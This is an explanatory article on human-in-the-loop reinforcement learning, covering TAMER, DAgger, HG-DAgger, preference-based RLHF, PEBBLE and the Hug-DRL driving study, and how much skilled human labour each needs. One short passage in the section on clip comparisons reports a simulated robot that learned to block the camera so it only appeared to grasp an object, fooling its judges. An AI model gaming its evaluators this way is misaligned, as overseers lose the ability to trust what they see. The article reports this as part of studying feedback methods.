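# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning in driving, robotics and language models, and its dependence on expert labour

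## What people contribute to reinforcement learning, and what counts as an expert

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a system learns by trial and error and people supply part of the signal it learns from. They may demonstrate a task, take over the controls when the system goes wrong, press a key to approve or disapprove, pick the better of two attempts, or grade an answer. Engineers have used these methods on simulated and real cars, robot arms and the language models behind chatbots. The people's time costs money, and some of them are skilled drivers, trained robot operators or physicians. How widely the methods can be used therefore depends partly on how much skilled labour they need and how much of it a program can take over.

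### Reinforcement learning in one example

A car can learn to keep its lane through reinforcement learning. Several times a second, its computer reads the *state*, which is how far the car is from the edges of the lane, which way it points and how fast it moves. The computer then picks an *action*, here a steering angle, and the car moves into a new state. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. An engineer writes the scoring rule, for instance 1 for every step inside the lane and 0 from the moment the car leaves it. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. Learning means changing the policy to make the total reward over the whole drive as large as possible.

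The sum matters, and a single reward can mislead. Suppose the car is drifting toward the right edge. Holding the wheel straight earns 1 now, and so does steering gently left, but with the wheel straight the car is off the road three steps later. The *value function*, written Q, is an estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Engineers usually shrink each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1:

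Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, steering left and then staying in the lane forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Holding straight is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value therefore steers left.

The learner starts with wrong estimates and corrects them from experience. A *replay buffer* stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step. In a common version, the learner draws records from the buffer at random and moves each estimate Q(s, a) a little toward r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In the example, the drifting car one step later has a value of 1.9, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 again gives 2.71. These updates spread low values at the road's edge back to the states where the car could still have turned.

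### Why engineers bring people in

The reward rule above is flawed because a car that never moves collects 1 per step forever. An engineer can add a bonus for speed, then a penalty for hard braking, then another for crowding the car behind, but each addition makes some new unwanted behaviour possible. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of simulated driving, describes writing one reward function that covers all driving behaviours as a significant challenge. Demonstrating the behaviour is often much easier. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example of a task that people can easily demonstrate but engineers struggle to score.

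Trial and error is also slow and dangerous. The car has to leave the road, probably many times, before its value estimates reflect how bad that is. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a car that learns to drive by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. Engineers can add safety constraints to the learning procedure, but Huang and colleagues point out that these only cap the probability of failure and have no mechanism for stopping a particular crash.

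Plain imitation avoids both problems. In *behaviour cloning*, an engineer records a person driving and trains a network to predict the person's action from the state, with no reward and no exploration. When the network drives, a small steering error puts the car slightly off centre, in a state that the recordings hardly cover because a good driver rarely visits it. The network's next prediction is worse, the car moves further out, and the errors compound. Even without drift, a policy that only copies a person is unlikely to outperform them.

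### Five forms of human input

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), lists demonstrations, evaluative feedback, preferences and advice about actions as the ways people take part in training. Two others matter for recent systems: takeovers, which combine advice with control, and written grades, which are common for language models.

| Form | What the person does | What the person must be able to do | What the learner receives |
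|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task while the system records | Do the task well through the machine's controls | An action for every state on the person's own route |
| Takeover | Watches, overrides the system, hands control back | Notice trouble in time and get out of it | Actions for states that the system's own errors produced |
| Evaluative signal | Presses a key for good or bad | Judge recent behaviour quickly | One number for the last action or few actions |
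| Preference comparison | Picks the better of two outputs or stretches of behaviour | Tell better from worse | One choice per pair |
| Written grade | Marks an answer, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) | Know the subject well enough to judge | One score per answer or per criterion |

A demonstration yields an action label at every time step, while a comparison yields a single choice after a person has looked at two whole attempts. Engineers can get more use out of comparisons by fitting a reward model to them. This is a network that predicts human judgements and can score new behaviour without a person present. Training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

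The timing of human input also matters, at least for machines that can hurt someone. Huang and colleagues contrast passive input, where a person evaluates behaviour or suggests good actions, with active input, where the person can take control. Passive input leaves a car without a safeguard while it explores. A person who can take control provides that safeguard but has to keep watching, and long supervision tires people.

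### TAMER: judging without performing

Knox and Stone built TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), an early system that learns from evaluative signals alone. A trainer watches the learner on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A program fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal this trainer would give for action a in state s. The learner then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

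The model does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads, so each key press directly labels recent behaviour and the problem becomes ordinary prediction. When the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may simply have looked away. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a new action came about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to label each one. To allow for reaction time, the program spread each signal over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

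Nine people trained Knox and Stone's system to play Tetris, and nineteen trained it on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group could not program a computer. The instructions allowed the Tetris trainers about 10 minutes for practice and about 15 for the real session. Human training produced fast early progress, but the final play was far below the best achieved by other methods. By the third game, the human-trained learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. When Knox and Stone ran Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns a value function from the game's own score, it reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. A genetic algorithm from earlier work learned nothing in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000.

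The trainers' technical background made little difference. On Mountain Car, the four without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen with one, or slightly better. Results still varied between trainers. Learners trained by the best five beat every Sarsa learner, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than a Sarsa learner tuned for twenty episodes. Knox and Stone chose the best and worst by their results, so some of the gap between the two groups must be luck.

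Knox and Stone also argued that people can judge performance on tasks they cannot do themselves, such as flying a simulated helicopter or moving a robot with more joints than any simple interface can control. Their experiments did not test this, because an ordinary person can play both games they used.

### Compounding error and DAgger

How much does drift cost an imitator? Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, with 1 for a mistake. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of the learned policy π and J(π\*) that of the expert. Suppose also that the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε, averaged over the states the *expert* visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell:

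J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The square arises because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with an average chance of about ε at each, and the learner may then keep making mistakes for up to T more steps. For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the learner can make up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes, one on every step, so the bound guarantees nothing. A hundred steps is 20 seconds of driving at five steering decisions a second. The error rate would have to fall to one in 10,000 to bring the bound down to one expected mistake.

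This is a worst case, and results on real tasks are usually better. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. With the same numbers, this gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with the one mistake that a test on the expert's own states would have suggested.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It trains the learner on the states that the learner itself gets into:

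1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task and records the states it visits. In some versions the expert's action replaces the learner's on a random share of steps, which shrinks over the rounds.
3. The expert labels every recorded state with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

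After enough rounds (a number that grows roughly in proportion to uT), one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + a constant that does not grow with T

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. The proof hands the task from expert to learner one step at a time. Each step handed over adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree, and there are T of them.

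For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the main term is u × 100 × 0.01, which equals u. On a wide road, where a good driver can correct a bad twitch of the wheel at once, u may be about 1, and the bound falls from 100 extra mistakes to about 1 plus the constant. If recovery takes five steps that each count as a mistake, the main term is 5. On a cliff road, where one error ends the drive, u approaches 100 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. The two bounds also measure ε on different states. In DAgger's bound, ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the learners visited over all rounds, and 1% on that messier collection may be harder to reach than 1% on a good driver's route. The result also assumes a "no-regret" learning procedure, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy.

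The experiments fit the theory reasonably well. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering for a kart on a track that floats in space, giving about 1,000 labels per lap. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had always jumped from a distance and the data contained no examples of getting free.

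More recent theory has weakened the case that the shortfall from plain imitation grows with the square of task length. Foster and colleagues analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network according to how little probability it gave to the expert's choice. They bounded the error over whole runs of the task. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner uses one policy throughout, and the policy's network can represent the expert's behaviour, then the performance lost through plain imitation also grows only linearly with task length. Without further assumptions, interactive labelling cannot improve on this.

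It is unclear how much of this applies to human teachers. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) describes people as acting on memory as well as on what they see, so they can label the same state differently on different occasions. Foster and colleagues find that the quadratic growth can return when an expert's actions vary, and that interaction does not in general remove it. The kart's controller was a linear function of a small image and probably could not represent human steering exactly, so it too falls outside their main assumption. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, but they consider current theory too coarse to explain when.

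### Choosing when to take over

DAgger requires an expert to label every state the learner visits. In the purest version, the car follows the learner's steering while the person turns a wheel that has no effect on the car, and the wheel movements are only recorded as data. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes the labels worse, since people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. Mixing in some of the expert's actions at random does not solve the problem, because the person's steering then affects the car on some steps and not on others, which feels like a lag in the controls and encourages overcorrection. Both versions also let a partly trained policy steer a real vehicle.

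HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated") leaves the choice to the person. The learner drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety with uninterrupted control, and returns it to the learner. Only the actions during takeovers become new training data. Later takeover systems share the underlying rule:

executed action = I × human action + (1 − I) × policy action

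Here I equals 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, so the car follows either the human or the policy, never a blend of the two. (Kelly and colleagues write g instead of I.) HG-DAgger uses only imitation learning. A reinforcement learner can use the same records in other ways, for instance by treating a takeover as evidence that the policy's last action was bad.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Every policy began with 10,000 labels from behaviour cloning and received 2,000 more in each of five rounds, though HG-DAgger needed fewer in the last round because its policy had largely stopped getting into unsafe situations. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in later rounds as the learner controlled the car more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived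 lag spoiled the labels, but they did not test that explanation separately.

They also tested the methods on a real car among simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 samples, behaviour cloning had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. The researchers caution that so little data limits the statistical significance, and the difference between one collision and none is almost no evidence that one method is safer. The staffing is more informative. Each session needed a safety driver in the car and a second driver, who saw the simulated obstacles, took control by turning an auxiliary wheel and gave it back with a button.

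So the person labels less but has to watch all the time and react fast. Kelly and colleagues say the method does not suit tasks where people cannot quickly recognise danger. They also took a step toward automating the watching. Their policy was a group of networks, and they set a threshold of "doubt" based on how much the networks disagreed when the driver took over. Policies that started in states above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. They proposed using the threshold in future to hand the car automatically to a more cautious controller.

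### Three meanings of "expert"

Researchers use "expert" for people with very different abilities, and sometimes for something other than a person. In the mathematics of imitation learning, the expert is the policy to copy, and Foster and colleagues stress that it need not be optimal. In Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state.

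Applied to people, "expert" can mean a skilled performer of the task, such as a good driver, or a trained user of the control interface. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, but doing it with a robot arm through a joystick takes practice. The word can also mean a subject specialist, such as a physician, who knows whether a medical answer is right and may never operate the controls. How hard it is to find more teachers depends heavily on which kind of expert a method needs. Training someone on an interface may take only a few hours or days, while training a physician takes many years.

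Retzlaff and colleagues instead divide the people involved into lay people, domain experts and machine learning specialists. They argue that all reinforcement learning has people in the loop, because someone must define the states, actions and rewards. Counts of labels and takeovers omit this engineering work.

Comparing the teaching labour in two systems requires five quantities: how many people taught, for how many hours, how many labels or takeover steps (time steps under human control) they produced, what skill they needed, and what the system then achieved. *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) calls the cost of labelling a significant bottleneck for self-driving cars, but a count of labels is a poor guide to cost until it is converted into time. The 15 laps that stopped the kart from falling produced about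 15,000 labels, or about 50 minutes of play at five labels a second. In the Mario experiment, the planner supplied 100,000 labels over 20 rounds, which would have taken a person about five and a half hours at the same rate. A physician grading written answers could spend several minutes on a single answer.

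## Simulated robots trained from comparisons of short video clips

TAMER needs a trainer to watch for as long as the system learns. A person can do that for a fifteen-minute Tetris session, but a neural network may need thousands of hours of play to get good at an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a reward model to score the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons back to two 2011 papers, but notes that researchers often cite the 2017 paper as the seminal work on RLHF. OpenAI later used the same kind of reward model for text in InstructGPT, a language model trained on the judgements of contract labelers.

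### The training loop

Three processes run side by side, so the policy never waits for a person:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
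3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far.

The reward model assigns a number to every time step, although nobody ever supplies the right number for a step. It has to infer these numbers from choices between whole clips. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip 1 and clip 2. Christiano and colleagues assume that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

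This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise choices into scores. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. If the predicted clip rewards are 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. The software therefore rescales the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread before the policy trains on them.

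The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all judged pairs:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, it is the other way round, and for a tie both are ½. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. Choosing clip 2 therefore changes the network more, raising the predicted reward of clip 2 and lowering that of clip 1. After several hundred pairs, the network predicts high rewards for the kinds of step that often appear in preferred clips.

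People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Under the plain formula, a wrong choice between clips whose rewards differ by 10 would produce a loss of about 10 and badly distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps any prediction at 95%, so the loss from one mistake can never exceed about 3.

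The software also has to choose which clips to show. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of people's choices, and averaged their predictions to score the policy. The software drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. If the models' estimates of the chance that a person prefers clip 1 are 90%, 92% and 95%, that person's answer would probably add little. If the estimates are 15%, 50% and 90%, at least one model is badly wrong, and the answer will correct it. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

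### What the judges did, and what the robots learned

The experiments used eight simulated control tasks, most of them with robots that walk, hop or swim, and seven Atari games. All have a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure the result. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They then taught three new behaviours for which no score existed.

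| Task | Judges | Comparisons per task | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated control tasks | Contractors; an author on two of them | 700 | 35 to 60 minutes at 3 to 5 seconds each | Close to training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 | About 5 hours | From failure on Qbert to beating the true score on Enduro |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | Authors | About 900 | Under an hour | Repeated flips with upright landings |
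| A two-legged robot running on one leg | Authors | 800 | Under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | Authors | About 1,300 | About an hour | Learned, but changes of background confused it |

People saw very little of what the policies did. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million steps the policy played. The labour was also cheap. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that five hours of judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one run about $25, and concludes that cutting the number of comparisons much further would save little.

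To see how much human error mattered, the researchers also ran the method with synthetic labels, for which a program always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the control tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on Enduro, a racing game in which a learner rarely overtakes anyone by chance, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

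The contractors did not know the tasks or the algorithm. For each robot they received one or two sentences on what to look for, and the general rule was to pick the clip in which "better things happen". For the one-legged Hopper, they were to favour the clip in which the middle of the robot moved right, and to use its height to break ties. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. They were to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the player had got into its situation.

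The Hopper is a better test than Tetris of Knox and Stone's claim that people can judge tasks they cannot perform. Making it hop means setting the forces at its joints many times a second. The contractors never had to do this, but they could still see in which clip the robot moved further to the right. Comparing the clips required none of the three kinds of expert. This counts against the idea that human feedback must come from skilled people, at least where success is easy to see.

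The researchers' own knowledge still went into the labels through the contractors' instructions. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels clearly worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, a hint from someone who knew what helps a robot learn to walk. The instructions were close to a written scoring rule, and the hours in the table don't include the time spent writing them.

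The evidence that lay people can teach new behaviours is thinner than the publicity suggested. DeepMind (2017) wrote in its announcement that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, even for new behaviours such as backflips. But in the paper, all the feedback for the new behaviours came from the authors. Judging a backflip requires little expertise, so contractors might have done as well, but nobody tested this. The comparison with programming is more convincing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the result looked less elegant than the backflip trained with under an hour of judging.

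Judges can only reward behaviour they can see in the clip. The standard scores for the control tasks include a penalty for large joint forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because forces are invisible on video. OpenAI describes a worse problem caused by the limited view. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. Without the lines, more skilled judges might have made the same mistake.

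### Why the judging has to continue during training

In a test with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, although this would be more convenient than collecting them throughout. Early clips show an untrained policy, so the reward model learns to tell bad play from slightly less bad play. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no early clip contained, and it trains on predicted rewards that are little more than guesses. Drift in behaviour cloning has a similar cause. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

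On the normal schedule, a quarter of the comparisons for the control tasks used clips from the untrained policy, and the rest were collected at a decreasing rate as training went on. People therefore had to be available on and off throughout a run, which took about a day on Atari, even though the labour came to only five hours. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and when one departed from the usual schedule, progress on Hopper became irregular.

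### Fewer comparisons with PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aims to reduce the number of comparisons needed, partly by making the first ones more informative. A new policy moves at random, so a person's choice between two of its clips is of little use. PEBBLE therefore begins with *unsupervised pre-training*, in which the robot explores for 10,000 steps without human input. The reward for each state is the logarithm of its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states in the replay buffer, so unfamiliar states earn more. By the time a person sees the first clips, the robot shows a range of movements.

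The second source of waste is discarding old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because every update of the reward model makes the stored rewards out of date. PEBBLE keeps the whole replay buffer and recalculates every reward in it whenever the reward model changes. This *relabelling* lets the policy learn from old experience many times, so it needs fewer steps to learn and tends to need less supervision.

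Lee and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated walking and running tasks. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true score. Their updated version of the 2017 method, even with up to 2,100 comparisons, did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true score. On the four-legged task, relabelling improved performance a lot, and pre-training improved it further. Choosing pairs by the reward models' uncertainty also helped on that task, but made no difference on the two easier ones.

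The researchers also trained simulated robots by comparing one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. A backflip took 50 comparisons, down from about 900 in 2017, and waving a front leg took 200. Another 200 corrected a robot that had earned top scores from a hand-written reward by walking on one leg. These demonstrations were not controlled experiments, so the drop from 900 to 50 only roughly indicates the saving.

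Robot arms needed far more comparisons. For six simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, the largest budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds each, a person would take between 42 and 69 hours to make 50,000, but a program made the comparisons for these tasks.

### Programs in place of judges

All of PEBBLE's benchmark results come from a *scripted teacher*, a program that always uses the true score to pick the clip with the higher total. It compares clips instantly and lets researchers repeat an experiment ten times. It also requires the reward function that human comparisons are supposed to replace, so it can test the learning algorithm but cannot label clips for a task that nobody knows how to score. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences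 still uses such a program instead of people, because of cost.

Testing with a perfect judge also makes the methods look better than they are. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers with human-like faults: some choose partly at random, some give more weight to the end of a clip, and some pick the wrong clip 10% of the time. PEBBLE and the 2017 method coped well with teachers that skipped hard pairs or declared ties, but often did badly when labels were wrong. Later researchers have added noise in the same way; *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, changes 16% or 28% of its scripted labels to imitate people.

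Random errors are a poor imitation of a person, however. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared their own choices with those of a scripted teacher and found frequent disagreement. In a maze, for example, they considered the robot's direction, while the script counted only the score within the clip. The standard reward model assumes that people judge a clip by adding up its moments with equal weight. When this model was trained on the researchers' choices, simulated walking and hopping robots that learned from it scored 62 on average, compared with 84 for robots that learned from the true reward. A reward model that can give some moments more weight and take earlier events into account raised the average to 84 using the same choices. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the equal-weight assumption and could be fixed without better judges.

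Kim and colleagues nevertheless hold that control tasks need feedback from experts in robotics and reinforcement learning, and that crowd workers' labels may be too noisy. They did all the labelling themselves and left a test with crowd workers to future work. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small test in which four people from outside robotics compared clips of simulated robot arms. On each of four tasks, the policies trained on their choices scored within two points of those trained on scripted labels. The largest drop from scripted to human labels, from 108 to 91, was on a walking task, for which the human labels came from Kim and colleagues.

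## A simulated car guided by 40 drivers: does the teacher need skill?

Unlike a person who picks the better of two clips of a robot, a person who takes over a car has to control it, and clumsy steering then ends up in the training data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, see the need for skill as a bottleneck, because methods that learn from human guidance usually need expert-level demonstrations, and professionals are costly and scarce. Their method, Hug-DRL ("human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning"), compares each human action with the policy's own choice before imitating it. The team, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested it with 40 people on a driving simulator and concluded that teachers need no particular skill or experience, though their own figures give good reason to doubt that.

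### Why storing the human's steering is not enough

Hug-DRL builds on TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles. There are too many angles to compare one by one, so a policy network outputs a single angle and a value network estimates Q for it. Training shifts the angle in whichever direction raises the estimate, so the policy drifts toward actions that the value network overrates. To limit this, TD3 trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate when it calculates the target r + γQ(s′, a′). If the estimates are 8 and 5, the target uses 5. Random noise added to the steering makes the car try new angles.

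A person can override the policy at any moment, under the same all-or-nothing rule as in HG-DAgger. The replay buffer stores the steering angle applied to the car and the takeover marker I from that rule. The value networks learn from the person's actions in the same way as from the policy's.

One of the baselines, HI-RL ("human intervention" reinforcement learning), does only this, so its policy can fail to learn from a person's correction. Suppose a van stands in the road, the policy steers slightly right of it, and a person takes over and steers well to the left. The value networks learn that the left-hand route is good, but the policy changes only by following the slope of the value estimate around its current steering angle. Any angle between the two routes leads into the van, so the estimate dips between them and the policy stays on the right.

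Hug-DRL deals with this by adding an imitation term to the policy's loss. With μ(s) for the policy's angle in state s, the loss on each stored step is

loss = −Q₁(s, μ(s)) + I × ω × (human action − μ(s))²

The first part is ordinary TD3, which moves the policy toward angles with a high estimated value from the first value network, Q₁. The second part applies only to takeover steps and pulls the policy's angle directly toward the person's, across the dip if necessary, with a strength set by the weight ω. A second baseline, IA-RL ("intervention-aided" reinforcement learning), also has an imitation term, but its weight is fixed, so it copies good and bad steering equally. Both baselines also penalise the car when a person has to take over.

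### The adaptive weight

Hug-DRL calculates the weight from the value network's opinion of the two actions:

ω = λᵏ × (max[exp(Q₁(s, human action) − Q₁(s, μ(s))), 1] − 1)

Here k is the training episode number and λ is a constant slightly below 1. This formula is from the journal version. The study's 2021 preprint, *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, includes a supremum (the least upper bound of a set of values), which the following example leaves out.

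If λ is 0.99, a value chosen here for illustration, then λᵏ is 0.90 in episode 10. In one state, the policy's own angle has an estimated value of −3.

- A good human action has an estimated value of −2. The difference is 1, exp(1) is 2.72, and the weight is 0.90 × 1.72 = 1.55. The policy moves toward the person's angle.
- A bad human action has an estimated value of −4. The difference is −1 and exp(−1) is 0.37, which the formula replaces with 1. The weight is 0.90 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the policy does not imitate it at all.

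By episode 300, λᵏ has fallen to 0.05, and the same good action would have a weight of only 0.08. Wu and colleagues use this decay because they want the policy to rely less on people as it matures. The exponential also favours large improvements over small ones. Before the decay, an advantage of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.1, and an advantage of 3 gives 19.

A bad action with a weight of zero stays in the replay buffer, and the value networks still learn from what followed. If the person steered into a barrier, the networks learn to assign a low value to steering there. This is the main reason to expect the method to tolerate unskilled teachers.

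However, the check depends on the value network, which has to learn to estimate how good an action is during the same training run. Its estimates are least reliable early on, when the policy most needs help, so the formula can reject good steering or give bad steering a high weight. By the time the estimates have improved, the decay has removed most of the imitation term. Experiments are needed to show how well the filter works between these two stages.

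### The driving task

The simulated car had to change lanes and overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road, approaching them at 5 metres per second, with pedestrians crossing in some episodes. The policy took a 45 × 80 pixel image as input, in which each pixel's value marked a type of object, and controlled only the steering. An episode ended at the finishing line or at the first collision. Hug-DRL uses a hand-written reward, although people can teach a car through takeovers without one. The reward penalises getting close to the road's edge or the vehicle ahead, steering jerkily and crashing.

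The teachers sat at a steering wheel in front of three monitors. Turning the wheel by more than five degrees gave them control, and control returned to the software once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. The teachers chose when to intervene, and their instructions were to keep the car on the road and away from obstacles, and to let go once it was behaving reasonably.

In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers practised on the simulator for 30 minutes. Each then guided three training sessions, one each with Hug-DRL, IA-RL and HI-RL, without being told about the different algorithms. Ten more cars were trained with TD3 and no human help. A Hug-DRL session lasted 500 episodes, and the teacher could watch and intervene in 30 out of every 100. Before the sessions, the researchers trained every policy network, including those of the unguided cars, by supervised learning on examples with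 the correct action attached. Without this pre-training, Hug-DRL's average episode lasted 84.8 steps instead of 93.1.

### Hug-DRL against the baselines

| Method | What a takeover changes | Gain in final reward over TD3 | Average episode length in training | Success rate on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | Value networks, and the policy through an adaptive weight | 34.4% | 93.1 steps | 100% |
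| IA-RL | Value networks, and the policy through a fixed weight | 10.1% | 83.2 steps | 65.3% |
| HI-RL | Value networks only | 20.9% | 75.8 steps | 76.9% |
| TD3 | No takeovers | n/a | 44.3 steps | 84.6% |

These figures come from the journal version. The preprint gives a gain of 31.9% for Hug-DRL, against 14.2% and 7.1% for the two other guided methods. Hug-DRL leads in both versions, but the order of the other two is less certain. The journal's discussion ranks IA-RL second, although its reward figures put HI-RL ahead. IA-RL does have longer episodes than HI-RL, which is better because a crash ends the episode.

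Hug-DRL also learned faster. It matched IA-RL's final reward after 171 episodes and, judging by the journal's efficiency figures, TD3's after about 133. But some of its advantage over TD3 in the training averages arises simply because those averages include periods when a person was steering.

The tests on new roads avoid this problem because the finished policies drove alone. One of the five test roads had no other traffic. On the other four, the researchers changed the positions or speeds of the surrounding vehicles, sometimes adding motorcycles and buses. Hug-DRL completed every drive. IA-RL and HI-RL did worse than TD3, which was trained without human help. Wu and colleagues suggest that undesirable human actions disrupted the car's learning and made it less robust. If they are right, even guidance from licensed drivers who have practised can be worse than none unless the algorithm filters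 it.

However, the success rates come from a small sample. The percentages are consistent with 26 drives per method, which would mean that Hug-DRL and TD3 differed by four failed drives. Two imitation learning methods, DAgger and behaviour cloning, reached 84.6% and 73.1%.

A further experiment tested whether a short period of guidance can improve a policy that already drives fairly well. Fifteen new participants practised for ten minutes, guided the car for ten episodes and then left it to continue for another 20. During guidance, all three methods earned average rewards between 1.02 and 1.06 per episode. Afterwards, Hug-DRL averaged 0.92 and IA-RL 0.76, while HI-RL fell to 0.19. HI-RL's large drop would be expected if the value networks learn from a person and the policy does not. The difference between Hug-DRL and IA-RL is much less convincing, because the standard deviations between participants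 were 0.35 and 0.50, respectively.

### Less watching

The main comparison used *intermittent guidance*, in which the monitors were off for 70 of every 100 episodes, so each teacher watched at most 150 of the 500. The same ten people later trained a car under *continuous guidance*, watching all 500. They controlled 25.0% of the steps, compared with 14.9% under intermittent guidance. At about 93 steps per episode, 14.9% is roughly 7,000 steps of human steering for one car.

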